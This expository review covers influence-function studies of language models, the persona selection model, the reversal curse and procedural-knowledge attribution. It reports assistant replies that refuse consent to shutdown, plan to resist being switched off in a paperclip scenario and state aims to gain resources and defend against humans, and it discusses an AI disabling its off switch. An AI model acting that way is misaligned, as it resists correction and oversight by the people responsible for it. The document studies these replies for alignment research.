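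The large model's text is clearly on the right subject, but the rest of its list is more mixed. Crowdworkers described the six most influential texts at each size. For the largest model, three concern AI, and the others are a paid internet troll's account of the job, a proposal for trading emissions permits, and a story about a slug that believes it is a snail without a shell. For the 6.4-billion-parameter model, only one of the six concerns AI, and the rest include pages on herpes viruses, baby monitors and the ketogenic diet. Relevance rises with size, but half of the largest model's top texts are loosely connected at best. The emissions proposal may rank highly simply because it is about trading.

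The damage in the cleaning-robot passage is to a floor and a potted plant. A model could learn from it how AI designers talk about harm, constraints and rewards, which is the vocabulary of the assistant's refusal, without learning anything about people's welfare or coming to care about it.

Measuring influence on the refusal alone creates a further problem. A passage on AI design should make almost any fluent answer to this question more probable, including one that welcomes the deal. An influence of 0.126 multiplies the probability of the refusal by about 1.13. If the same passage multiplied the probability of an acceptance by 1.2, then training on it would tilt the model toward accepting. To find out which texts favor refusal, researchers would need to trace the difference between the two answers:

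influence on refusing rather than accepting ≈ (1/N) (g_refuse − g_accept)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_m

Here g_refuse and g_accept are the gradients for a refusal and a similarly worded acceptance. Dai and colleagues used roughly this method to trace grammatical preferences, but Grosse and colleagues did not use it for the refusal.

### An objection to being shut down

In the "shutdown" query, the user says that an experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing and learning, enjoys living, and does not consent.

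For the smallest model, all of the top 20 texts share short phrases with this reply but little else. One is a history of the Anglican Church in America after the Revolution. Another is a news report about an Israeli government that has "no right to continue existing" without a majority, and a third is a complaint about stock-market colleges that want to "continue existing".

The most influential text for the largest model is a scene from a science-fiction novel in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, tells the crew how much it enjoys working with human beings and asks why they have to leave. In the second text, a man dying of thirst in the desert stares at a snake and decides that he will die there. Grosse and colleagues call the second text a striking example of abstract generalization, because a reply about switching off a machine seems to draw on the human survival instinct. In a third text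 they cite, a writer's body, brain, depression and anxiety argue with one another through a day of chronic illness. They see in all three texts a desire to keep living or operating when an end is near.

The text about illness is weaker evidence than the other two. It came from the keyword-filtered search, which only considered texts that shared words with the query. Its theme is also ambiguous, because the character called Depression wonders whether they could just stop breathing, but the writer ends by expecting to make it through.

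The full top ten from the unfiltered search is more mixed than these examples suggest. Four of the ten involve AI or a machine mind: the scene with Hal, a file of stock chatbot replies about emotions, a story about a domineering home assistant, and a comment thread addressed to a visiting machine intelligence. In a fifth, aliens are deciding whether to let humans "continue existing", a phrase the reply also uses. A political blog post about jihadists contains "dependence on the continuation of", which is close to the assistant's statement that its existence "depends on the continuation of" the experiment. The list also includes a fable about geometric shapes, a legal argument about consent to organ donation and pregnancy, and a story about a fraudulently purchased truck. Grosse and colleagues describe the influential texts for this query as largely science fiction about lifelike AIs, which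 may be true further down the ranking but overstates the pattern in the first ten.

The home assistant is the only machine in the ten texts that acts for somebody's welfare. For its owner's own good, it freezes his bank cards, tells a woman he has met that he no longer wants to see her, and refuses to unlock the front door so that he can't go out for a takeaway. This story influenced a reply in which an assistant defies its user, so a text about looking after someone can evidently support an answer that has nothing to do with care.

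Shared phrases can't explain the whole list, because the same ten texts also influenced the Korean and Turkish versions of the query. Grosse and colleagues infer that the desert story matters because of the man's will to survive. This is plausible, but they did not establish it, and the passage also contains a strange voice, a snake and much inner monologue. A researcher could rewrite the passage so that the man is merely bored, then recompute its influence. Grosse and colleagues recommend such experiments, but report only ones on invented facts and word order.

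### Paperclips and power

In the "paperclips" query, the user asks for a good plan to produce many paperclips and invites the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent with a goal. The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to shut it down and continuing until resources run out. The exchange follows the paperclip maximizer, a well-known thought experiment in which a powerful AI with a trivial goal uses up everything people need. The text printed for the smallest model mostly repeats the word "paper" (0.910), while the text for the largest discusses machines that might become self-aware and hide their abilities until humans can no longer interfere (0.075).

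In the "superintelligent" query, the user asks about the assistant's goals. The assistant answers that it aims to become superintelligent, acquire as many resources as possible and defend itself against threats from humans. The smallest model's text is jumbled advice about servers for the game Minecraft, where players gather resources and defend themselves against "other hostile players" (0.229). The largest model's text is an article on the dangers of AI (0.088). Its author explains that a robot told only to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

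That author is warning readers about such machines, yet the warning makes the model more likely to answer as one of them. A similar article ranked first for the refusal in "trade", so writing about AI risk ranks highly both for a reply that declines to do harm and for replies that plan it. Such writing seems to supply the subject and vocabulary, and something else must determine whether the reply declines to do harm or plans it.

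A clearer example is the third-ranked text for the paperclip plan, an interview about abolishing suffering in which one speaker argues that a compassionate ethic must extend to the whole living world. If a text's moral outlook determined its influence, this one should favor caring answers. Instead it ranks near the top for a plan that ignores everyone's welfare, probably because it also discusses superintelligence and posthumans. The second-ranked text is a philosophical argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. Grosse and colleagues describe the top texts for these two queries as almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI, but the interview and the simulation argument are two of the five texts they print for the paperclip query. The five are connected because the same circle of writers tends to discuss all their subjects. The model has learned an association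 between topics, which is more abstract than a shared phrase but is little evidence about its values.

### How far the inference to imitation goes

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant's role-playing came from imitating examples in the training data and from descriptions of how certain agents behave. They found no sign of simple copying, and the influential texts mostly show or describe behavior like the assistant's. They therefore say the imitation occurs "at a high level of abstraction".

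They also considered whether the model had worked out for itself what would serve a goal. If it had, they would expect some influential texts about complex plans, but they saw none. They call this "weak evidence" against planning, and add that imitation already explains the answers, so no more elaborate explanation is needed.

The absence of texts about complex plans from the top of the list is only weak evidence against planning. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that planning and imitation start out equally likely, and that such texts would reach the top of the list 30% of the time if the model were planning and 5% of the time if it were imitating. Finding none would then lower the probability of planning from 50% to about 42%. Even 30% may be too high, because a general ability to plan could come from a vast number of chess games, recipes, project schedules and computer programs.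 Such texts could have more influence in total than the top-ranked ones without any of them ranking near the top. For example, a thousand stories with an influence of 0.05 each add up to 50, while a million ordinary texts with an influence of 0.0001 each add up to 100.

Another reason for doubt is that the formula relies on a linear approximation, so it misses learning in which several parts of the network have to change together. Learning to plan would presumably require such changes.

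The influential texts might look the same even if the model were reasoning about goals. One of the top five for the paperclip plan is an essay on why an AI with almost any goal would try to gain power, and the coffee passage gives a reason for disabling an off switch. A model could learn from these texts only that fictional AIs behave this way, or it could learn the argument and apply it.

The same doubts apply to caring answers, since a concept of welfare learned from millions of ordinary texts would be just as hard to detect. The role-playing results give good reason to think that large models imitate at the level of topics and characters, but they barely support the claim that the models lack a concept of welfare.

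### What a pretrained model leaves out

All of these calculations used pretrained models, so they concern only what Grosse and colleagues call the model's "initial repertoire", not why post-training favored one answer over another. Suppose a pretrained model would refuse the trade in 20% of its replies, and post-training raises this to 95%. The cleaning-robot passage might help explain why the model could write the refusal at all, but the increase would come from example replies and people's preferences, which the calculation did not include.

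Grosse and colleagues mention that the early assistant often role-played a misaligned AI and then added a disclaimer that the role-play was unrealistic or unethical. The disclaimer may well come from post-training, and it probably reveals more about the assistant's values than the role-play does, but none of these queries includes one.

The formula is hard to apply to post-training, which uses so few examples relative to the model's billions of parameters that a great many parameter settings fit them equally well. Which setting the model ends up with depends on how the training algorithm updates the parameters and on what the model learned in pretraining, and current influence functions don't model this. For instance, a habit of saying "I'm so sorry" and a concept of other people's welfare might both fit ten thousand kind replies, and the model would tend to adopt whichever one pretraining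 had made easier to learn. The formula may therefore leave out the step that determines whether a caring answer depends on a phrase or on a concept.

The second gap is that the assistant ran on a larger model than any of the four. The "trade" list had one text about AI at 6.4 billion parameters and three at 52 billion, and it could change again with a larger model. The assistant's model might have drawn on texts about people where a smaller one drew on texts about robots, or on even more writing about AI safety.

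### The persona selection model

Filling the first gap requires a theory of what post-training does. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe one in *The Persona Selection Model*. They have found it useful over the past few years for predicting how assistants behave, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

The theory starts from what prediction requires. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, a model has to keep track of what each of them believes and wants. Pretraining therefore gives a model a large repertoire of characters, or personas, which includes real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Each training example gives more weight to characters who would plausibly write that reply and less weight to characters who would not. In its strictest form, this is Bayesian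 updating:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(reply 1 | prompt 1, character) × P(reply 2 | prompt 2, character) × …

Marks and colleagues think the strict form goes beyond the evidence, but it makes the idea easy to illustrate. In the example of the user whose father has died, suppose that only three characters are available: a considerate colleague, a flatterer and a brisk clerk. Developers first train the model on the condolence and the offer to ask for more time. The colleague would write this reply with probability 0.5, the flatterer with probability 0.3 and the clerk with probability 0.02. They then train the model on a reply that gives another user unwelcome but necessary advice, which the colleague would write with probability 0.4, the flatterer with probability 0.05 and the clerk with probability 0.2.

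| Character | Before post-training | After the condolence | After the unwelcome advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate colleague | 20% | 50% | 86% |
| Flatterer | 30% | 45% | 10% |
| Brisk clerk | 50% | 5% | 4% |

The condolence almost rules out the clerk but barely helps distinguish the colleague from the flatterer, because both would write it. The unwelcome advice does distinguish them. On this theory, the character behind a caring answer depends on the whole set of training examples, including many unrelated to grief.

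The theory also blurs the contrast between imitation and concepts. The assistant's reply to the bereaved user would be an imitation, since the model is predicting what a considerate character would write. But Marks and colleagues argue that to make this prediction, the model needs a picture of the character's psychology, including its preferences, beliefs and goals. For a considerate character, that picture would have to include some grasp of what is good or bad for people, so the kindness should extend to the dog in the hot car and the patients' records. However, they expect that emotional language, such as the words of sympathy, would probably just mimic what is common in the pretraining text if developers left it alone in post-training.

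The 2023 lists fit the first half of this theory well. Marks and colleagues name HAL 9000 as a bad role model for AI assistants, and HAL tops the list for the shutdown reply. They also wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about a secret goal it must not reveal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded this goal, so it most likely came from stories about AI.

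Marks and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' activations that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists before post-training, where it represents helpful, professional kinds of people. Some conversations, including emotional ones, moved the models away from the Assistant end of this direction, and their behavior became less like an assistant's. If this holds generally, the Assistant character may be least stable in the conversations where a caring answer matters most.

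### Doubts about the persona account

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulated character and has no goals of its own. At the other end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, post-training might add a simple router that chooses which character to present and so pursues an aim that none of the characters has.

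One experiment counts against the purest form of the operating-system view. A user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant calculating how to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants with different tasks, it consistently favored the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the pretrained version was usually close to even.

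The model was writing the user's words here, so a neutral simulator should have treated the coin as fair. The aversion to harm also affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have acquired the preference, the Assistant's traits may affect how the model writes other characters, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that post-training can make a preference against harm apply beyond the replies developers trained the model on.

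Other findings complicate the theory without overturning it. Most internal features carry over from pretraining, but a small share appear only afterward, and these often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions. Refusing to do harm may therefore depend partly on features that pretraining did not produce. Marks and colleagues also warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the theory look better supported than it is. Another result favors the theory. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a pretrained model would, whereas a hidden agent with its own goals would presumably show itself more often in such cases.

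For caring answers, the most serious rival explanation is the router, which selects the character an assistant presents. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximize engagement, which learns to present whichever character will keep a given user talking, though none of the characters needs to have that aim. Post-training on people's preferences could produce something similar, because people tend to prefer sympathetic replies. The bereaved user would get a considerate colleague, whose concern would be consistent while that character was in use. A user who wanted encouragement for a reckless plan might get an enthusiastic friend instead. Even a thorough study of the considerate colleague would not reveal when the assistant would switch characters.

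The persona account can explain this case too easily, since the enthusiastic friend could count as another trait of the Assistant. To test the two accounts against each other, researchers would need requests where the kind reply differs from the pleasing one. For example, a user might write that he has stopped taking his heart medication, feels wonderful and wants to be congratulated. A stable, considerate character would urge him to call his doctor, while a router trained on approval would be more likely to congratulate him.

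## Invented facts and reversed word order

Rewriting a text and recomputing its influence can show which part of the text matters. The rewritten text does not have to come from the training data, because the formula requires only its gradient. Grosse and colleagues ran such experiments after noticing that the top-ranked texts for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the man.

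### Zorald Pfaff and gleem

They invented two facts, so that the model would have to learn something new. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", completed with "Zorald Pfaff". The other was "Gleem is composed of", completed with "hydrogenium and oxium". They then scored many versions of each fact as if each version were a training text. The pattern was the same for both facts:

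| Training sentence | Influence on the answer "Zorald Pfaff" |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same meaning and the name still after the office | Stays high |
| Name removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Lower |
| Unrelated sentence | Near zero |
| Name moved in front of the office | Much lower |
| Name in front, office removed | Same as with the office included |

The score held up across quite different paraphrases, which is evidence against surface matching. But the last two rows show that this generalization is narrow. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" states the whole fact, and anyone reading a list of influential texts would call it relevant. Yet it scored no higher than a text that gave the name and didn't mention the office. All of its remaining influence came from making the name more likely.

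Translation showed the same effect. One query was an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by a Mandarin translation. In the 52-billion-parameter model, most of the 100 most influential texts also had English before Mandarin. When Grosse and colleagues swapped the order of the languages in an edited version of one of these texts, its influence fell from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for a text in Mandarin alone.

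The paper reports that swapping the order cut the influence of such texts at least tenfold, whereas the influence of this one fell only about fourfold. Subtracting 0.020, the influence Mandarin has by itself, removes most of the gap, leaving 0.096 before the swap and 0.010 after it. In the same model, English texts about survival influenced Korean and Turkish replies about shutdown, so a model can evidently connect a topic across languages and still learn translation in one direction at a time.

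### Why order might matter

Grosse and colleagues suggest that word order matters because a model's lower layers process the words already read, while its upper layers predict the next word. When a model trains on "The first President of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", the lower layers represent the office and the upper layers learn to produce the name. When the sentence is reversed, the lower layers represent the name and the upper layers learn to produce the office. The lower and upper layers do not share parameters, so learning to process Pfaff's name does not teach the model to predict it.

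The method may exaggerate the effect, because EK-FAC ignores curvature entries that link different layers. Suppose the answer depends on one parameter in an upper layer and the reversed sentence on one in a lower layer, so that their gradients are g_q = (1, 0) and g_m = (0, 1). EK-FAC then gives an influence of 0. If the true curvature were 1 for each parameter and −0.5 between them, the influence would be 0.67, leaving out the factor 1/N. Grosse and colleagues also warn that full training might generalize across word orders in ways that their local estimates cannot capture, and only a retraining test can settle whether it does.

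### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran such a test at about the same time in *The Reversal Curse*. They made up facts about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name always came before the description for some facts and after it for others. They then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

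For facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but its accuracy was 0.1% when it was given the name and asked for the description. For facts with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set, so it had not even partly learned the reverse direction. This closely matches the Astrobia result and makes it unlikely that the low influence scores were only an artifact of the approximation.

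Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on other facts in both orders. But when the prompt contained the statement, GPT-3 reversed it almost perfectly. The models could draw the inference, and failed only when they had learned the statement in training. Similarly, a model might reason well about a principle of kindness in its prompt but make little use of the same principle in its training data.

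In one experiment, which tested behavior rather than knowledge, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" Some instructions gave the question before the answer and others gave the answer first, but both kinds required the same behavior. On questions for which the models had seen only the instruction, accuracy was above 80% when the question came first and below 7% when the answer came first.

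### When models can learn the reverse

The failure depends heavily on the training objective, so it is not a fixed limit of neural networks. Next-word prediction on "A is B" trains a model to produce B after A, but never A after B. On one reversed task, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found accuracy of about 80% for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. Masked diffusion models, which recover hidden words, also suffer less from the problem (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that ordinary models also improve greatly if they train on each text backward as well as forward.

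In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found little sign that models store a fact and its reverse as a single concept, even when they can recall both. They trained models to recover hidden words, which brought accuracy on reversed questions to between 17% and 100%, depending on the model and the dataset. But accuracy was 0% whenever training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. The activations for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart. In one type of model, a simple classifier could not tell a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with something unrelated. The models seem to have stored the two directions separately. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, though, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters.

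*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can reverse facts without reversed data. Ma and colleagues added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data of a one-billion-parameter model. These sentences contain no new information, but accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 50%. They also proved that the method works in a one-layer model, assuming that a relation and its inverse, such as "husband" and "wife", already point in opposite directions. The result is a little less surprising than it looks, because another of their example sentences, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", comes close to stating the reverse relation.

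Reasoning before answering helps too. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then trained it to think at length about what it remembered. It became good at combining facts and did well above chance on pure reversals, where it proposed candidate names and checked each one in the direction it had learned. The knowledge was still stored in only one direction, and the model made mistakes when checking, so it did much worse than when the facts were in its prompt. An assistant that reasons this way could use a training text that has almost no influence when it answers directly.

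### The Pangolin experiment

In all these cases, the training text contains the words of the correct answer, but a description of good conduct may contain none of the words a well-behaved assistant would use. For example, "The assistant comforts people who are grieving" does not include "I'm so sorry about your father". In the Astrobia experiment, removing the answer's words reduced the influence to near zero, which might suggest that such descriptions teach a model very little.

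Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested this with seven fictional chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of these seven in conversation, and then asked the models to reply as each one. With 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6% on average, against 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 different paraphrases of each, it scored 17%. So descriptions can change a model's behavior, at least when the training data include them in many different wordings.

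Results for Pangolin were mixed. With the standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 model never answered in German, although it did well as a chatbot that gives antonyms. A harder version identified the chatbot only indirectly, for instance as the assistant made by a company called Latent, so the model had to combine "Latent makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". With one wording of this prompt, GPT-3 models did answer most questions in German. This sensitivity to the prompt suggests that the ability is fragile. These runs also included example conversations with three other chatbots, one of which answered in French, so the models had an example of a chatbot following a similar description.

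Another experiment is more convincing because it has a proper control. Berglund and colleagues trained two versions of LLaMA-7B, an open model, one with the descriptions of Pangolin in its training data and one without. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many replies and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. The prompt asked Pangolin, in English, for a movie review. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and any reply in German earned 10 more. The version trained on the descriptions soon answered in German 88% of the time, while the other version never learned to do so. The descriptions had made German just likely enough for the model to produce some German replies, which the reward then reinforced.

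Kindness could work similarly. Descriptions of considerate assistants in pretraining might give a kind reply only a small probability, which post-training then multiplies. Developers who train a model on a constitution, a document describing how it should behave, also rely on descriptions to affect behavior.

Statements have a weaker effect when training examples conflict with them. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned a Llama chat model on conversations in which it refused every medical question. They added statements that it should give advice about certain body parts, none of which appeared in the conversations. The statements raised the log-odds of giving advice by 0.58, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.8%, although Meinke and Evans put it at 3%. In a related task about the gender of teachers in various countries, statements still had an effect when the test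 mentioned only the capital city, so matching keywords can't be the whole explanation. The effect grew surprisingly little with model size.

### What the scores can miss about kindness

The comparison between copies and paraphrases exposes a weakness of influence functions. They treat each text separately and assume that effects add up. If a paraphrase has about the same influence as the original description, they predict about the same total effect from 300 copies as from 300 paraphrases. In the Pangolin experiment, only the paraphrases had a clear effect. Much of what a model learns from descriptions of kindness might come from their variety, in which case no single description would need a high influence score.

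Word order could also cause attribution to miss some of these texts. "A considerate manager offers more time when an employee's father dies" puts the kind act before the situation that calls for it. A bereaved user's message comes before the assistant's reply, so this sentence might score lower than one that starts with the death, even though both give the same advice. It is unclear how far the Astrobia result extends to such cases, because the name Zorald Pfaff was new to the model, while its training data describes bereavement many thousands of times, in every order.

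The scores can also make a model's generalization look more abstract than it is. A letter of condolence could rank near the top for its sympathetic phrases alone, just as the reversed Astrobia sentence owed its influence to the name. Its rank would then not show that the model has learned to respond to grief with sympathy. To check, a researcher could keep the phrases and change the occasion, so that the writer is "so sorry" about a delayed parcel. If the influence hardly changed, it would not depend on the connection between grief and sympathy.

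## Arithmetic and factual questions in two Cohere models

Grosse and colleagues judged abstraction mostly by reading the top-ranked texts and deciding whether they seemed related to the answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2025) replaced much of that judgment with measurement. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues asked whether a model that solves a math problem has learned a procedure or retrieves answers it saw in pretraining. A similar question arises for caring answers, because a concept of welfare, like a procedure, should apply to cases that no training text describes.

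The researchers studied two sizes of Cohere's language model Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from that data, about 2.5 billion tokens in all, and computed each document's EK-FAC influence on 100 queries per model. Forty queries required reasoning, 40 required recalling a fact, and 20 were controls that resembled the others but required neither.

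Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose these tasks because the models got at least 80% of such problems right. The influence scores cover the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The factual queries asked for things like the height of the tallest mountain, and the researchers chose them so that each model got half wrong.

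### Whether the same documents help with different questions

If a model has learned how to calculate slopes, a document that helps it with one pair of points should help about as much with another. Ruis and colleagues tested this with the correlation between two queries' influence scores across all 5 million documents:

r(q, q′) = Σₘ (Iₘ(q) − Ī(q)) (Iₘ(q′) − Ī(q′)) / √[ Σₘ (Iₘ(q) − Ī(q))² × Σₘ (Iₘ(q′) − Ī(q′))² ]

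Here Iₘ(q) is the influence of document m on query q, and Ī(q) is the average influence on that query. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

In the smaller model, pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. One worksheet on the order of operations ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. A trivia list that gives the height of Everest ranked in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions.

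Slope questions also resemble one another on the surface, so the controls matter. One control states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for the slope. Its average correlation with the real slope questions was only 0.05. But some controls correlated with each other. For example, the correlation was 0.38 between a question about how many kids are in a bus and one about how many marbles are in a jar, both of which state the answer.

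Ruis and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. For each task, they found the highest correlation between any of its questions and a query outside the task, then counted how many of the 190 pairs of questions within the task had a higher correlation.

| Model and task | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|
| 7B, two-step arithmetic | 84 of 190 |
| 7B, slopes | 120 of 190 |
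| 35B, slopes | 138 of 190 |
| 35B, linear equations | 34 of 190 |

The researchers concluded that the correlations reflect procedures in three of the four cases, but that those for linear equations are mostly superficial. The larger model was also less reliable at equations, reaching 80% accuracy only when the researchers limited them to ones with positive solutions.

Format also matters in the other three cases. Two slope answers from the larger model were identical except for the numbers, and their correlation was 0.89. Two from the smaller model used the same formula and reached the same result, but one had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. Two factual answers, on the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva, had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both were short and put the key word in quotation marks.

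The control questions resemble the real questions more closely than the control answers resemble the real answers, which is a weakness because the scores concern the answers. A real slope answer states a formula, substitutes the coordinates and divides, while the control answer mostly repeats a given number. A stricter control would keep the layout of a real answer but change the procedure, for instance by adding the coordinates instead of subtracting them. The attribution formula can score such an answer even if the model would never write it.

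The procedures the models appeared to use were also narrow. Calculating slopes and doing two-step arithmetic both involve subtraction, but scores for one did not correlate with scores for the other. The correlations for Command R therefore show generalization only across different numbers within the same kind of problem. Procedural data can help more widely, though. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that models did better on two commonsense benchmarks after training on abstract procedural data.

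### How much the answers depended on single documents

Ruis and colleagues also compared the size of the influences. Longer answers usually contain more information, so they divided each score by the answer's information content, −log p(answer | prompt), measured in nats. An answer with a probability of *e*⁻²⁰ contains 20 nats, so a document with an influence of 0.1 on it has an influence of 0.005 per nat.

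Documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and that influence varied less from query to query. Both differences were larger in the 35B model. For a factual question, the influence depended heavily on whether the sample included documents about that fact. The researchers took these results as a sign that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason.

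Answer length could explain part of this. The reasoning answers are generally longer, and a document that makes some words in an answer more likely may make others less likely. An answer four times as long would contain about four times as many nats, but if the document's effects on different words were independent, a typical influence score would only double. Influence per nat would then halve even if the model worked in the same way. The controls had higher and more variable influence per nat than the reasoning queries, but many of their answers are short, so they don't rule out an effect of length.

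Another measurement suggests the opposite. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total positive influence on reasoning than on facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it, but they also suspect noise. For the slope question where influence was most concentrated in the top documents, the most influential document was a page of viewing times for a 1946 lunar eclipse in Kiribati. Influence per nat seems to be weaker evidence of abstraction than the correlations.

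### Whether influential documents contained the answers

A model that retrieves its answers should be strongly influenced by documents that contain them. The researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for each query, using keywords and a larger Cohere model, and checked the results by hand. They found the answer for 55% of the factual queries in the 7B model and 30% in the 35B model. They found it for only two reasoning queries in the smaller model and none in the larger, even though they also counted answers whose steps appeared in separate documents.

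The figure is probably lower for the larger model because its questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. Chang and colleagues traced the same facts at every model size and saw the opposite trend.

If answers to reasoning questions are missing from the top 500 documents, that is informative only if the sample contained them. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, the researchers found the result of at least one step in documents outside the top 500. For example, a post about a number puzzle contains "4+5=9" and ranked 2,140th for a query that begins with 5 + 4. But they found a full answer outside the top 500 for only one arithmetic query. For slopes and equations, they found the results of only three steps, so the absence of answers from those top 500 lists means little.

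Some documents containing the result of a step did rank highly. In the smaller model, 9 of the 43 such documents that the researchers found were in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of the 73 documents that answered a factual query. The difference is clear, but smaller than in the headline figures.

For 16 of the 20 slope queries in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger, the 100 highest-ranked documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. One was a JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line through them. These documents are probably the most persuasive evidence in the study, because they give the method without the numbers in the query.

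Code was also far more common among the most influential documents than in the training data as a whole. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) reported a related result for fine-tuning data, where difficult code examples strongly influenced math reasoning. In the Cohere models, however, code was just as overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely. A type of text can therefore strongly influence answers without consistently making them more likely.

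### The retraining test and its limits

To check that EK-FAC finds examples that affect accuracy, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on two sets of reading questions: DROP, which includes questions that require counting or subtraction, and RACE, which is multiple choice. They removed the examples EK-FAC ranked as most influential and fine-tuned the original model five times on the rest. They then compared the results with those from removing random examples or the examples ranked highest by plain dot products of gradients.

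| Examples removed | Accuracy after random removal | After removal by dot product | After removal by EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 of 8,000 from DROP | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 2,500 of 10,000 from RACE | 81% | 79% | 74% |

EK-FAC clearly found examples that mattered, although its advantage over the dot product was modest on DROP and disappeared when the researchers removed 1,000 examples. The main limitation is that the test used fine-tuning examples, while the study's conclusions concern pretraining documents. Repeating the test on even part of the pretraining data would have required an extremely large amount of compute.

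The sample of pretraining data is also small, and it might have missed rare documents that the models rely on. The rankings would then cover only the less important documents. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the top documents were relevant and the control queries gave different results. Reliance on rare documents does seem far-fetched for subtracting small numbers, which must be common in any large body of text.

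A more technical problem could matter greatly for assistants. The researchers took the answers and query gradients from models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but the document gradients and curvature from the base models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* derives a formula that connects the two stages, assuming that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values. Leaving out constant factors, it is:

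influence ≈ g_q(fine-tuned)ᵀ (G_fine-tuning + λ₁I)⁻¹ (G_pretraining + λ₂I)⁻¹ g_m(pretrained)

The Cohere study effectively replaced the first inverse with the identity matrix, which ignores the curvature from fine-tuning. In a test on a 560-million-parameter model, the two-stage formula traced facts to their sources better than a single-stage version when damping was light, though still far from perfectly. The single-stage version used only the fine-tuned model, so it was not exactly the Cohere method.

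Ignoring this curvature could change the ranking for caring answers. Suppose thousands of post-training examples have already taught an assistant when to say "I'm so sorry". Changing the parameters that control the phrase would then sharply increase the fine-tuning loss. The two-stage formula would reduce the influence of pretraining texts that merely contain the phrase, but the Cohere method would still rank them highly.

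### Later training experiments

Several later papers test parts of this argument by training models. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Ruis, asked whether a model can carry out a procedure it has only seen described. They invented Python functions and fine-tuned models on the code for 100 of them, without showing the functions in use. This alone taught the models little or nothing about what the functions would return. Qwen3-14B, an open model, got 37% of the answers right when it had first trained on 100 other functions with both code and worked examples.

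A document that describes a procedure can therefore teach it, but the model may first have to learn how descriptions relate to behavior. Cook and colleagues say that earlier work, including the Cohere study, did not separately test whether a description alone is enough. The JavaScript slope function may have ranked highly partly because the models had already seen many worked examples of slope calculations.

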